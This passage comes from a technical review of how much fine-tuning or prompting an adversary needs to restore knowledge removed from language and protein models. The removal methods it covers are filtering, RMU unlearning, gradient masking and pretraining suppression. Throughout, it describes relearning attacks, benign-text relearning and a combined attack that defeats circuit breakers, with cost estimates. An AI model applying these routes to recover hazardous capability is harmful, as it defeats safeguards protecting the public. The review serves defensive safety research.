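The filtered medical models matched their baselines on loss but still failed to answer medical questions, so matching on loss alone doesn't show that the protein models recovered. They seem to have recovered, because they also caught up on the mutation test, and with fewer tokens than they needed on the phage group's loss. By the end of fine-tuning, they still lagged on a few individual mutation datasets, but never by more than 0.136.

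The team also further trained three versions of the largest model (unfiltered, filtered, and filtered and then recovered) on laboratory measurements of mutations. On viral proteins left out of this training, the recovered version finished within 0.001 of the unfiltered one. The filtered version was 0.063 behind, but that difference was not statistically significant because there were so few viral proteins to test on.

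Extra training on measurements from non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of the filtered model's gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. An adversary with a fixed target, such as the original unfiltered model's performance, could therefore get part of the way there with data the filter had always allowed. When the unfiltered model received the same extra training, the gap narrowed much less, from 0.116 to 0.091.

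### Gap, speed and size

Maiwald and colleagues explain the rise in tokens with the gap and the closing speed, the two quantities in the earlier formula T = G / v. Computation brings in the size of the model as well:

C ≈ 6 · N · T = 6 · N · G / v

Suppose one model has *k* times as many parameters as another and a gap *g* times as wide, and it learns *s* times as fast. It then needs *g*/*s* times as many tokens and *k* · *g*/*s* times as much computation to close the gap.

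For example, take a small model that starts 0.10 nats behind its baseline and closes 0.20 nats per billion tokens. It needs 500 million tokens. A model four times its size learns twice as fast, at 0.40 nats per billion. It needs only 375 million tokens if its gap is 0.15 nats, but 750 million if its gap is 0.30 nats. The table shows how each measure changes from the small model to the large one:

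| | Gap grows 1.5-fold | Gap grows 3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning tokens | × 0.75 | × 1.5 |
| Computation | × 3 | × 6 |
| Share of pretraining, same pretraining data for both | × 0.75 | × 1.5 |
| Share of pretraining, data grows with size | × 0.19 | × 0.38 |

When the gap triples, the larger model needs 750 million tokens whether it was pretrained on the same amount of data as the smaller model or four times as much. A team that measured this as a share of pretraining data would report a 50% increase over the smaller model in the first case and a decrease of more than 60% in the second.

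### Problems with measuring speed

The evidence that larger protein models learn faster is that they had gained more on both tests after 500, 2,000 and 5,000 steps, although the loss results stop at 650 million parameters. But a model that starts further behind its baseline can gain more without closing the gap at a faster rate. Suppose one model starts 0.02 nats behind and another 0.16, and each closes half its remaining gap every 500 steps. In the first 500 steps, the first model gains 0.01 nats and the second gains 0.08, eight times as much. The larger models' greater gains may therefore reflect faster learning or only a larger starting gap.

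Dividing the gaps in the earlier table by the token counts wouldn't settle this, because the two columns cover different proteins. Most of the average gap comes from retroviruses, which account for about 77% of the 3-billion-parameter model's extra loss under the filter that removes only viral proteins. The token counts are for phages and unclassified viruses, which contribute very little to the gap.

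This mismatch matters because the filtered model caught up first on the proteins where it started furthest behind. At 650 million parameters, it started at least 0.36 nats behind on the group dominated by retroviruses and had caught up by the first check, after at most 131 million tokens. On the phage group, it started only about 0.07 nats behind but needed over 918 million tokens to catch up. The first gap was therefore at least five times as wide but closed with at most a seventh of the training. The phage group wasn't short of training data, since it made up about 70% of the fine-tuning sequences.

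One possible reason is that retroviral proteins are easy to learn. The unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.05 nats on them, compared with 1.64 on the family it predicted second best. If a family follows regular patterns, a baseline trained on it will predict it very well, which widens the gap, and a filtered model will learn those patterns quickly once it sees them. Size may have a similar effect, because whatever helps a large baseline learn a subject during pretraining should also help a large filtered model learn it during fine-tuning. The gap and the learning speed would then tend to rise together, so a wide gap would be less reassuring than it looks.

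The level that fine-tuning can eventually reach matters as well. A model that trains on nothing but viral proteins may end up better at them than its baseline. The recovered 650-million-parameter model, for instance, was 1.9 percentage points better than its baseline at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch. Suppose that fine-tuning would eventually carry a model *m* nats past its baseline, and that it closes the distance to that final level at a steady rate *r*. The distance is G + m at the start and m at the moment of recovery, so

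T = ln(1 + G / m) / r

With a gap of 0.40 nats and an *m* of 0.80, this gives 0.41 / r. With a gap of 0.07 and an *m* of 0.01, it gives 2.08 / r, or about five times as many tokens for a much narrower gap. These values of *m* are invented, but they show how the order of recovery could arise even if the model learned about both groups at the same rate. They also suggest that size could matter in another way. If a larger baseline has already learned nearly everything it can from the viral data, fine-tuning has less room to overshoot that baseline, and recovery takes longer.

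The main result still holds, since the number of tokens needed to recover rose with model size up to 650 million parameters. But this evidence weakens the explanation that the count rose because the gap grew. Nobody has shown that the larger gap caused the increase, and within a single model the proteins with the widest gap were among the quickest to recover.

### Why the language models seemed to show the opposite

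Rathi and Radford found that larger language models recover after a smaller share of their pretraining. In the protein models, the share rose from about 0.1% at 150 million parameters to about 0.3% at 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues note this conflict and mention that their own models all had the same pretraining budget.

The pretraining budgets are enough to explain why the two trends point in opposite directions. If the protein models had trained on data in proportion to their size, as the language models did, the share would have fallen by a factor of 1.1 to 1.9 from 150 million to 650 million parameters, and by a further factor of 3 to 6 from there to 3 billion. This calculation assumes that changing the amount of pretraining would not change the number of fine-tuning tokens needed, which nobody has tested.

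The results still disagree, but less, when compared by tokens. As Glarou and Jaggi's filtered medical models grew ninefold, the tokens they needed fell by about a quarter with document filtering and rose by about 40% with token removal. The protein models grew only 4.3-fold, but the tokens they needed rose between 2.3- and 4-fold.

Differences in the gap may explain some of this. In the medical models, the gap on exam answers stayed roughly flat with document filtering and grew by about a quarter with token removal. In the protein models, the gap nearly doubled between the model with 150 million parameters and the one with 650 million. The number of tokens therefore rose most where the gap grew most, as the formula predicts. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only three series of models and the gap is measured differently in each domain.

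The pretraining budgets probably don't explain the remaining difference. Maiwald and colleagues measured the gap several times during pretraining and found that it kept widening. With the broadest filter, the 650-million-parameter model was 0.058 nats behind after a sixth of its training and 0.147 behind at the end. If the smaller protein models had trained on less data, their gaps would presumably have been narrower, so the gap would have grown even more steeply with model size. The larger language models did train on more data, so the number of tokens should have risen faster with size for them, but it barely rose. However, all the fine-tuning runs on protein models started from the end of pretraining, so the effect of the budget on the number of tokens is a guess.

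All three studies use a similar recovery criterion, the point at which a model matches the loss of its unfiltered counterpart, but the choice of test material still matters a great deal. At 650 million parameters, the protein model needed at least seven times as many tokens to recover on phages as on the retrovirus group. A loss averaged over medical articles also mixes easy and hard material, so early recovery on the easy part can hide slow recovery on the rest. Nobody has split the medical results by topic to see whether the number of tokens needed to recover rises with model size for some topics.

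The type of data is a plausible but untested explanation. The filtered medical models could close some of the gap with their baselines by learning how research articles are written, which took very little text at any model size. The protein models had no such shortcut, because the viral sequences came from the same database as the rest of the data and the baselines had already trained on those sequences. Roland and colleagues also removed most of this shortcut, and found that a fixed amount of text restored less of the missing subject in larger models. That result fits the explanation, although their larger baselines had also trained on far more of the removed text.

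The fine-tuning settings could also have contributed, since the protein study didn't search for the best learning rate for each model, as both medical studies did. Rerunning the fine-tuning with a separate search at each model size and more frequent checks on the largest model would show how much of the rise is real, without any new pretraining.

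## Why the method of removal changes the trend

In most of the experiments so far, the model never learned the removed subject. Post-training unlearning, by contrast, often leaves much of the knowledge in the weights, so an adversary only has to uncover it. Uncovering a lot of knowledge may take no more training than uncovering a little, so there is less reason to expect the amount of training needed to rise with model size. There is good evidence that unlearned models keep hidden knowledge, but much less on how the training needed to uncover it changes with size. The relearning margin grew most with size for a method that works during pretraining, and hidden knowledge doesn't explain that growth.

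### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Suppose a small model learns 1,000 facts about a subject in ordinary training, and a larger model learns 3,000. If a filter keeps both models from learning any of these facts, an adversary has to teach the small model 1,000 facts and the larger model 3,000 to match their unfiltered versions. Even if the larger model needs only half as much text per fact, it needs 1.5 times as much text in total as the small one.

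Suppose the developer trains both models on everything and then applies a method that only blocks them from stating the facts. Retraining on 100 facts might remove the block in either model, and the other facts would then come back too. If the larger model needs half as much text per fact as the smaller one, it would also need half as much text in total to remove the block.

In the earlier formula T = G / v, the gap *G* is what a filtered model has to learn. For hidden knowledge, *G* gives way to the strength of the block, *B*:

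T = B / v

If *B* stays the same while the learning speed *v* rises as models grow, the margin shrinks. The erosion argument depends on a larger model having no more to relearn than a smaller one, which could well be true for hidden knowledge.

Real methods probably fall in between. Unlearning may destroy some facts and block access to others, and a filtered model may have partly learned some facts from text the filter missed.

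### How RMU works

The developers of the WMDP test introduced RMU in 2024, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still calls it one of the most widely used unlearning methods. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer uses. RMU picks a random direction *u* and trains a few layers to minimise

average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over forget-domain tokens + α · average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over other tokens

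Here *h*(*t*) is the model's representation of token *t*, *h*₀(*t*) is the original model's, *c* sets how far RMU moves forget-domain representations, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves the representation of every forget-domain token towards the same meaningless point. The second keeps the representations of other text where they were.

According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), RMU is very sensitive to keywords, and once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, it distorts the representations of all the tokens that follow. The layers that RMU doesn't train still contain whatever they had learned, so retraining may only need to remove this distortion to recover the knowledge.

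### Recovering facts without teaching them

Deeb and Roger designed a test that distinguishes uncovering a fact the model still holds from teaching it again. They collected sets of 785 largely unrelated facts, such as the years of different events, and unlearned each set from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. If the model couldn't infer the test facts from the training facts, any that came back must have been in the weights all along.

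The experiments tested three unlearning methods: RMU, raising the loss on the forget domain, and training on wrong answers. Whenever unlearning had done little damage to other subjects, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining. That ratio slightly exaggerates the recovery, because a model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 65%, for example, the retrained model would score 57%, which is about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original model's score.

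Two further experiments make the result more convincing. In the first, a model that had never learned the birthdays of invented people scored at most 31.2% on the test questions after the retraining. In the second, a model was taught the birthdays in the first half of its layers and then made to unlearn them in the second half, so it certainly had hidden knowledge. Unlearning cut its accuracy to 32%, and retraining raised it to 92%.

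Deeb and Roger point out that a low score on this test would not prove that the knowledge was gone. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest.

The adversary doesn't need any of the removed material, either. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrained unlearned models on general, public background text that did not contain the answers to their test questions. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. In one set of experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 5.9 before unlearning, between 1 and 1.7 after unlearning with each of three methods, and between 5.1 and 5.2 after retraining. When the unlearning method was RMU, retraining easily restored multiple-choice answers, but the team could not get the model to complete sentences. Multiple-choice tests, which Deeb and Roger also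 used, may therefore exaggerate how much usable knowledge returns.

With language models, it is hard to rule out that the retraining text leaked some of the removed knowledge. Image classifiers allow a cleaner test because they are small enough to retrain from scratch without the removed examples. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made a classifier unlearn 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes, which cut its accuracy on them to about 50%. They then fine-tuned it only on the images it was meant to retain, and its accuracy on the removed photographs rose to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without those photographs stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning.

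This happened with many unlearning methods. The most resistant ones had moved the weights furthest from their original values, and the team used this finding to design more resistant methods. The result depended on the photographs being unusual. Unlearning typical aeroplanes made little difference, presumably because a classifier can recognise an ordinary aeroplane without having seen that particular picture.

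These results cover methods from 2024 and early 2025, and later methods have improved. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a method that leaves less knowledge for Deeb and Roger's retraining to recover, even when the models being compared appeared to retain equally little beforehand. But a method can still appear to work better than it does. In *RepSelect* (2026), older methods seemed to remove a harmful tendency well, but a single pass through the retraining data almost completely reversed their effect.

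### Why unrelated text can work

Hu and colleagues illustrated one mechanism with lists of first names. They trained a model to memorise lists in which "Anthony" and "Mark" repeatedly appeared together, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Retraining it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" also brought back "Mark", because unlearning had made both names unlikely but left the strong link between them intact. With seven copies of the pair in each list, the model produced it every time after 17 retraining steps, but with one copy it never did.

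*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the sentence structure of the retraining text usually matters more than how closely its topic relates to the removed material. The team re-examined an earlier benchmark that had ranked retraining texts by topic relevance. The more relevant sets were often larger, so models had trained on them for more steps. When the team gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result, most of the advantage disappeared. For facts about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored the removed facts about as well as passages about the character.

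They then made a model unlearn ten invented authors and compared how well two retraining sets restored its ability to give each author's full name. One set contained other questions about the same authors, many of which included the author's name. The other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors. The second set consistently restored more of the forgotten names. In one example, after 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on the first set restored nothing, while retraining on the second restored names within a few steps.

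Unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard wording of the answers. Every answer began with something like "The full name of the author is", so each unlearning step trained against the same phrase, while each name appeared only in its own answers. The team found that the loss rose more on the standard wording than on the names. Retraining on similar sentences restored the wording and, with it, the names.

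When the team paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the effect largely went away. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, no names came back. The model's average score on the authors it was supposed to remember also rose from 0.16 to 0.31, on a scale where 1 is best. So at least part of this weakness comes from the unlearning data, and developers can fix that part.

A block on a phrase is unrelated to how much a model knows. A larger model may have memorised far more answers that the same phrase would normally elicit, and restoring the phrase could make all of them accessible again.

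A test straight after unlearning might not reveal the difference either. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), larger models had memorised more of the material before unlearning, but models of all sizes had similar forgetting scores afterwards. If unlearning only hides knowledge, the larger models could still hold much more of it than the smaller ones, despite their similar scores.

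It is less clear that hidden knowledge is easier to recover from larger models. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) compared how much unlearned knowledge prompting could recover from models of different sizes. With both unlearning methods it tested, prompting recovered less about Harry Potter from larger models. For facts about politicians, prompting recovered more from larger models with one of the methods. Prompting is also a different attack from fine-tuning.

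### Half-known facts are quicker to learn

The unlearning studies mostly measure how much knowledge returns after a set amount of retraining. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (January 2026), Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured how quickly a model learns individual facts and whether already partly knowing them helps. They taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the codes for 800 medical terms from a standard list. For example, the code for ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251.

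Before any training, the researchers asked the model for each code 50 times, with some randomness in its answers. If at least one answer was correct, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of that code. A lucky guess at a seven-digit number is unlikely, so even one correct answer is reasonable evidence that the model had learned something.

On average, the model learned codes with latent knowledge after 2.9 passes through the training data and other codes after 11.4. By the end of training, after 20 passes, it had learned 98% of the codes with latent knowledge and 70% of the rest. Among the codes with latent knowledge, those it had got right more often beforehand took an average of 1.0 pass, compared with 3.4 for the others.

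Common terms are easier both to half-learn in pretraining and to learn later, which could explain some of this. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how often the terms and codes appear in medical papers, and for how many diseases researchers have linked to each term. After these adjustments, the model still learned codes with latent knowledge at about 2.7 times the rate of the others. This figure is an average over all of training, because the advantage changed over time.

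They also repeated Deeb and Roger's basic idea with a list of genetics terms. They trained the model on 400 of the terms' codes and tested it on others. Only 22 of 379 unseen codes became correct, mostly ones the model had latent knowledge of. Retraining on some facts therefore brought back others mainly when the model already half-knew them.

The study used one model size, so it can't show whether larger models have more latent knowledge. If they do, that would affect filtering as well as unlearning, because any facts that a filtered model had half-learned from leaks would take less retraining to recover.

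### Confining a subject to removable weights

Selective gradient masking tries to avoid this by letting the model learn the subject, but only in weights that the developer later deletes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, which introduced the method in December 2025, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and used biology as the forget domain. In each block of the network, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which relate tokens to each other, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately. Training then depended on the label of the text:

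1. Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights.
2. For a tenth of the other text, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, so that the model learned to work without them.
3. The remaining text trained the whole network as usual.

After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

The method is designed to handle biology text that the classifier misses. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, training on unlabelled biology text also changes mostly those weights, so deleting them removes much of what the model learned from that text.

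The team measured this with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The rest of the network had therefore learned the equivalent of less than 1% of the unlabelled text, whereas a filter would have let all of that text through.

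This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, whereas people who worry about filter leaks expect it to rise. But the models were tiny, and the result concerns what they learned in pretraining, so it doesn't show that larger models take longer to retrain.

The team tested retraining only on the 254-million-parameter model, using equal amounts of biology and other text. The table shows how much biology text each version needed to match the baseline. The stricter filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

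| Removal method | Biology tokens to match the baseline |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filter for biology only | 85 million |
| Stricter filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The Wikipedia text contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Matching the baseline took about two-thirds of that much biology text after strict filtering or masking, and about a tenth after RMU. It seems unlikely that RMU removed most of the knowledge, since so little training brought it back.

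Masking performed like filtering even though the full network had learned some biology. This means the result depends on what the final weights contain, whether or not the model saw the subject during training. However, the masked model was slightly worse than the filtered ones on general subjects, which could have slowed its retraining. Compared with partly trained filtered models that were equally good at general subjects, it improved faster at first than the one with the weaker filter, then followed nearly the same path. The researchers suggest that masking had removed some of the biology only superficially.

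Masking also slowed learning of general subjects by about 5%. That slowdown may be acceptable where labels are poor, but the experiment shows no advantage for masking over a strict filter in resistance to retraining.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

The method with the clearest rise in relearning cost adds an active step to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi call it DETER. They first remove the documents that score highest for medical content, until these make up 20% of the training text. They keep the most medical of these documents, worth 5% of the text, for suppression. Training then repeats a simple cycle:

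1. Take 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered text.
2. Take one step on the medical documents that raises the loss instead of lowering it.

Leaving aside the optimizer's adjustments, an ordinary step changes the weights θ by

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(retained text)

and a suppression step changes them by

θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(medical text)

where ∇L is the direction that increases the loss fastest, η is the learning rate and *c* is the strength of suppression, normally 5. The ordinary steps repair damage to other subjects, and the extra steps add only about 2% to the computation.

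The table gives the number of tokens each model needed to match its unfiltered baseline on medical articles. The last column is calculated from 20 pretraining tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Suppression | Token filtering | RMU | Suppression, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.39 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.47 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.010% |
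| 521 million | 1.58 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 2.09 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 0.010% |

With suppression, the number of tokens needed to recover the removed knowledge rose more than fivefold as the models grew ninefold. At the largest size, it was about 20 times the number needed with document filtering alone, up from three times at the smallest. But it still fell as a share of pretraining, and at the price assumed earlier, the computation for 2.09 million tokens on the largest model costs only about four cents.

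At the largest model size, Glarou and Jaggi used the stricter token filter mentioned earlier (20% of tokens instead of 15%) and lowered the suppression strength from 5 to 3. The weaker suppression probably makes the rise in the suppression column smaller, since greater strength made retraining harder until the effect levelled off. They pretrained each model only once, so some of the jump between 224 million and 521 million parameters could be chance.

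The larger models also went through more suppression. Training included one suppression step for every 50 ordinary ones, so the smallest model had about 140 suppression steps and the largest about 1,260. The rise might therefore come from the number of suppression steps as well as from model size. Two results provide some evidence against this. When the researchers suppressed the smallest model two and a half times as often, at a lower strength chosen to do similar damage to general ability, retraining became slightly easier. RMU used as much medical text as suppression did at each model size, and it showed no rise.

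The timing of suppression seems to matter a lot. In a 521-million-parameter model, the team raised the loss on the same medical documents after pretraining, while penalizing changes to the model's predictions on other text. This increased the retraining needed by only 6% over document filtering, while suppression during pretraining increased it more than 13-fold.

As with RMU in Rathi and Radford's experiments, a high loss before retraining is a poor guide to how much retraining the model needs to recover. In one experiment on the smallest model, the team had both kinds of step share the optimizer's running averages of past training steps. Before retraining, the model's loss on medical articles was 11 nats above the baseline, compared with 0.5 nats when the averages were separate. But nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few retraining steps, and both versions took about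 the same number of tokens to recover.

The fivefold rise also depends on the test. When the 521-million-parameter models matched the baseline on medical articles, their loss on the correct answers to medical questions was still higher than the baseline's, by 2.32 with suppression and 2.34 with token filtering, even though the suppressed model had needed nearly nine times as many tokens to match the baseline on the articles. With longer retraining, suppression protected the answers no better than token filtering did, and at the largest size its advantage disappeared sooner. The changed settings may explain part of that, but the growing margin on medical articles could overstate how much harder medical knowledge becomes to restore.

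### What hidden knowledge explains

Hidden knowledge explains why unlearning is so much easier to undo than filtering at a given size, but it is less useful for explaining the trends in the last table. The effort needed to undo RMU stayed almost flat there, as one would expect from a method that hides knowledge. However, Glarou and Jaggi had applied RMU to models trained without most medical text, so those models had little medical knowledge to hide.

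Their RMU results instead show how much training it takes to remove the block itself. At every size, RMU needed about 40,000 to 50,000 more tokens than document filtering alone, or roughly one training step. At 521 million parameters, RMU's loss on medical answers began 5.35 above the baseline's. By the time its loss on medical articles matched the baseline's, the gap on answers had fallen to 1.63, close to the 1.54 for document filtering. Retraining had removed the block and left a model very similar to the filtered one. The extra training barely changed with model size, which fits the idea that *B* doesn't grow with the model, although a difference of one step is too coarse to rule out a small trend.

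Rathi and Radford's comparison, which treats RMU as an alternative to filtering, bears more directly on hidden knowledge. As their models grew, RMU became easier to undo relative to every kind of filter, which the theory predicts. But a ratio can't show whether unlearning became easier to undo or filtering became harder to undo. To find out, researchers would have to unlearn a subject from unfiltered models of several sizes and count the tokens needed to restore it. Running Deeb and Roger's test on the same models would show whether the share of hidden knowledge also changes with size.

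The missing documents alone don't explain the fivefold rise with suppression, because the models filtered without suppression lacked the same documents and showed no such rise. Suppression must have left the weights in a state from which medicine is harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training, a small model uses much the same internal features for medicine as for other subjects, so suppression damages all of these subjects. A larger model may separate the subjects sooner, which would let suppression affect medicine more selectively. Their finding that starting suppression early became relatively more effective in larger models is consistent with this, but they have not yet examined the models' internal features to check.

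## Learning a removed subject from the prompt

A relearning margin measures how much training it takes to put a removed subject back into a model's weights. But a model can often help with a subject it never stored if the missing text is in the prompt or a search tool can find it. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models did well on questions about the removed subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Finding an answer in a passage is much easier than learning a whole subject from a prompt. There is little direct evidence on how either ability changes with model size.

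### Reading compared with retraining

In-context learning means using information in the prompt without changing the weights. The model's representation of each token draws on the tokens before it, so a fact on the first page can affect the answer to a question on the last. The effect ends with the conversation, and the user has to supply the text again in the next one. Fine-tuning has a lasting effect because it changes the weights. One person can retrain an open-weight model and upload it, and everyone who downloads that copy gets the restored knowledge.

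Reading is also cheaper per token. Of the roughly 6 · *N* operations that training needs for each token, about 2 · *N* go into making the prediction and 4 · *N* into working out how to change the weights. A prompt needs only the first part. If a user asks *Q* questions and each requires *K* tokens of reading, the total is

C ≈ 2 · N · K · Q

Fine-tuning on *T* tokens costs 6 · *N* · *T* once, so the two routes cost the same when

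Q = 3T / K

The number of parameters cancels out, so model size affects this comparison only by changing how much text each route needs. *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million fine-tuning tokens. If each question requires ten papers of 10,000 tokens, fine-tuning takes less computation than putting the papers in the prompt only after about 9,000 questions. Relating every token to all the earlier ones takes extra computation in a long prompt, which might lower that number to about 3,000 for a model the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Even then, the first answer would cost one or two cents, compared with around $50 for a fine-tuning run that didn't fully restore the subject.

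Learning from the prompt is limited by the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A window of a million tokens, which some commercial models have offered since 2024, would hold the half a million tokens that Roland and colleagues used to retrain their models on each subject, but less than 1% of the 150 million tokens of scientific papers in *Deep Ignorance*. A search tool gets around this limit by picking out a few relevant pages, but the user or the model has to know what to search for, which is harder for a model that lacks knowledge of the subject.

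The filtered protein models can hardly learn a removed subject from the prompt, because they take in one protein at a time and can't process a paper about viruses. Their safety margin therefore comes closer to depending only on how hard it is to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning.

### Examples in the prompt and model size

The idea that larger models learn more from a prompt goes back to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, by Brown and colleagues. They tested eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, giving them no examples of a task in the prompt, one example, or as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. Averaged over dozens of tests, accuracy rose steadily with model size without examples and faster with them, so larger models benefited more from examples.

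This evidence is weaker than it looks, as one of the tests shows. In that test, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Adding examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and raised the largest model's by about 10. The examples mainly showed that the answer should be a single word, and the largest model already knew enough English to find it. They contained no information about the passages in the test. Brown and colleagues themselves said it was unclear whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its examples or just recognised tasks it had seen in training.

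If examples only help a model use what it already has, they should help an unlearned model that still has the removed knowledge much more than a well-filtered one. A result from O'Brien and colleagues fits this. They put 16 questions with their correct answers in the prompt before asking filtered models other questions about the removed subject, so the examples did not supply the missing facts. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered baseline, and the filtering held up particularly well when the models could not see the answer options.

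Park and colleagues' invented news items are a better test of learning, because no model could have seen them before. Most of the models could use an item when it was in the prompt, but fine-tuning them on the item itself worked badly. Measuring only fine-tuning would therefore have greatly underestimated how well these models could use the news. However, the items were a few sentences long, so the results don't show whether a model can learn a whole field from the prompt.

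### A language from one grammar book

Learning Kalamang is closer to learning a whole field. Fewer than 200 people in eastern Indonesia speak this language, and the web has almost no text in it. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences between Kalamang and English. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters matched a reference translation. The best models scored about 45 in each direction. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 52 translating into English and 57 translating into Kalamang.

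So the models of 2023 got a good part of the way to a human learner's score from written material alone, but it is less clear what they learned. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) separated the book's explanations from its example sentences. The explanations describe, for instance, how *leng* ("village") becomes *lenget* ("villager"), which then takes the ending *=at* when it comes last in the object of a sentence. The examples pair a Kalamang sentence with its English translation, such as "He gathered the village people." Almost all the improvement in translation came from the paired sentences. A conventional translation model fine-tuned on such pairs did about as well as a large language model with the book in its prompt.

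A model can do much of a translation by matching words and copying patterns from paired sentences, whereas applying a rule from its description is closer to what a student does with a textbook. If the same holds for removed knowledge, worked examples in a prompt would help more than theory. This is a guess, because copying helps more in translation than in most technical subjects.

A subject's obscurity is also a poor guarantee that a model hasn't seen it. O'Brien has pointed to research suggesting that larger models memorise a larger share of their training documents. A larger model that does better with the Kalamang book might be learning more from it, or might remember a few pages about the language that a smaller model forgot. A filtered model's results are ambiguous in the same way if some of the removed subject got through the filter.

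### Tests built on new information

Newer tests are designed to rule out recall by using information that models can't have seen. *CL-bench* (2026) has 1,899 tasks based on 500 collections of background material, and each collection contains the information needed to solve its tasks. In February 2026, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the most of any model tested.

*From Context to Skills* (2026), which uses the same tasks, separates this ability from two easier ones. Finding a passage in a long document requires only search and comprehension, and following a few demonstrations requires only picking up a simple pattern. In the shared tasks, a model must reason from unfamiliar knowledge, apply an unfamiliar system of rules, carry out a procedure, or work out how something behaves from data.

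Solving fewer than one in four tasks suggests that a model with the right documents was still far from mastering the subject, but the score may understate how well models learn. Each task has about 17 checks. If a task counts as solved only when an answer passes all of them, a model that passes each check 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. A partly correct answer could still be useful to someone who knows enough to fix it.

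GPT-5.1 is also about a year old, so current models probably do better. Even a large improvement wouldn't show that size caused it, since successive models differ in training data, training methods and how long they reason before answering. The cause makes little difference to an adversary, because anything that helps a model learn from documents weakens the protection that filtering provides.

*From Context to Skills* also tests a method between reading and retraining. A model practices on each body of material for five rounds, with five tasks per round, and writes reusable "skills" from it. This takes more computation than reading the material once but doesn't change the weights, so a margin measured in fine-tuning tokens would not count any of the practice.

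### Filtered models with the book open

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from their fine-tuning dataset and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about them. Each question had to have one correct answer that an expert would know without the abstract, and it had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial for one who had it. The models answered the questions once "closed-book", without the abstract, and once "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

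In the open-book test, the filtered models and the unfiltered baseline both performed well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand text about them. This isn't surprising, because the team had tried hard to preserve general biology knowledge and reading comprehension, and a model with both can follow most of an abstract on a related subject.

The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so they test only whether a model can find an answer in the text, not whether it could combine ten papers, notice that two of them conflict, or turn a method into a working plan. The models had not been trained to follow instructions. The experiment shows that a filtered model can use what it reads, but it included only one model size, so it can't show how this ability changes with size.

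Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It disrupts the processing of the subject itself, wherever the information comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking gave wrong answers even when the abstract contained the correct one.

But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no biology data, quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, although the same training did not restore the removed knowledge in the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models before giving them the abstracts, and none of their defences withstood this combined attack.

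A fine-tuning margin leaves out the combined attack. To put the subject back in the weights, an adversary has to close the gap *G*, which may take hundreds of millions of tokens. But an adversary who supplies documents in the prompt only has to remove the block *B*, and if the model has no block, no fine-tuning is needed. Filtering can widen *G* by any amount without affecting this second route.

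A company that keeps its model's weights private can also benefit from the model's ability to use what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train its model on filtered data and connect it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. A virologist would then get full answers, while an anonymous user would get a model that doesn't know the subject. If the weights are open, the company can't control which database a user connects to the model.

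### Agents that look things up

Early in 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, gave this as one reason why the company did not rely on data filtering to protect against chemical and biological weapons. Months earlier, Anthropic had published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which reported that filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. Filtering therefore removed only a third of the model's accuracy above guessing, though it did not harm the model's useful abilities.

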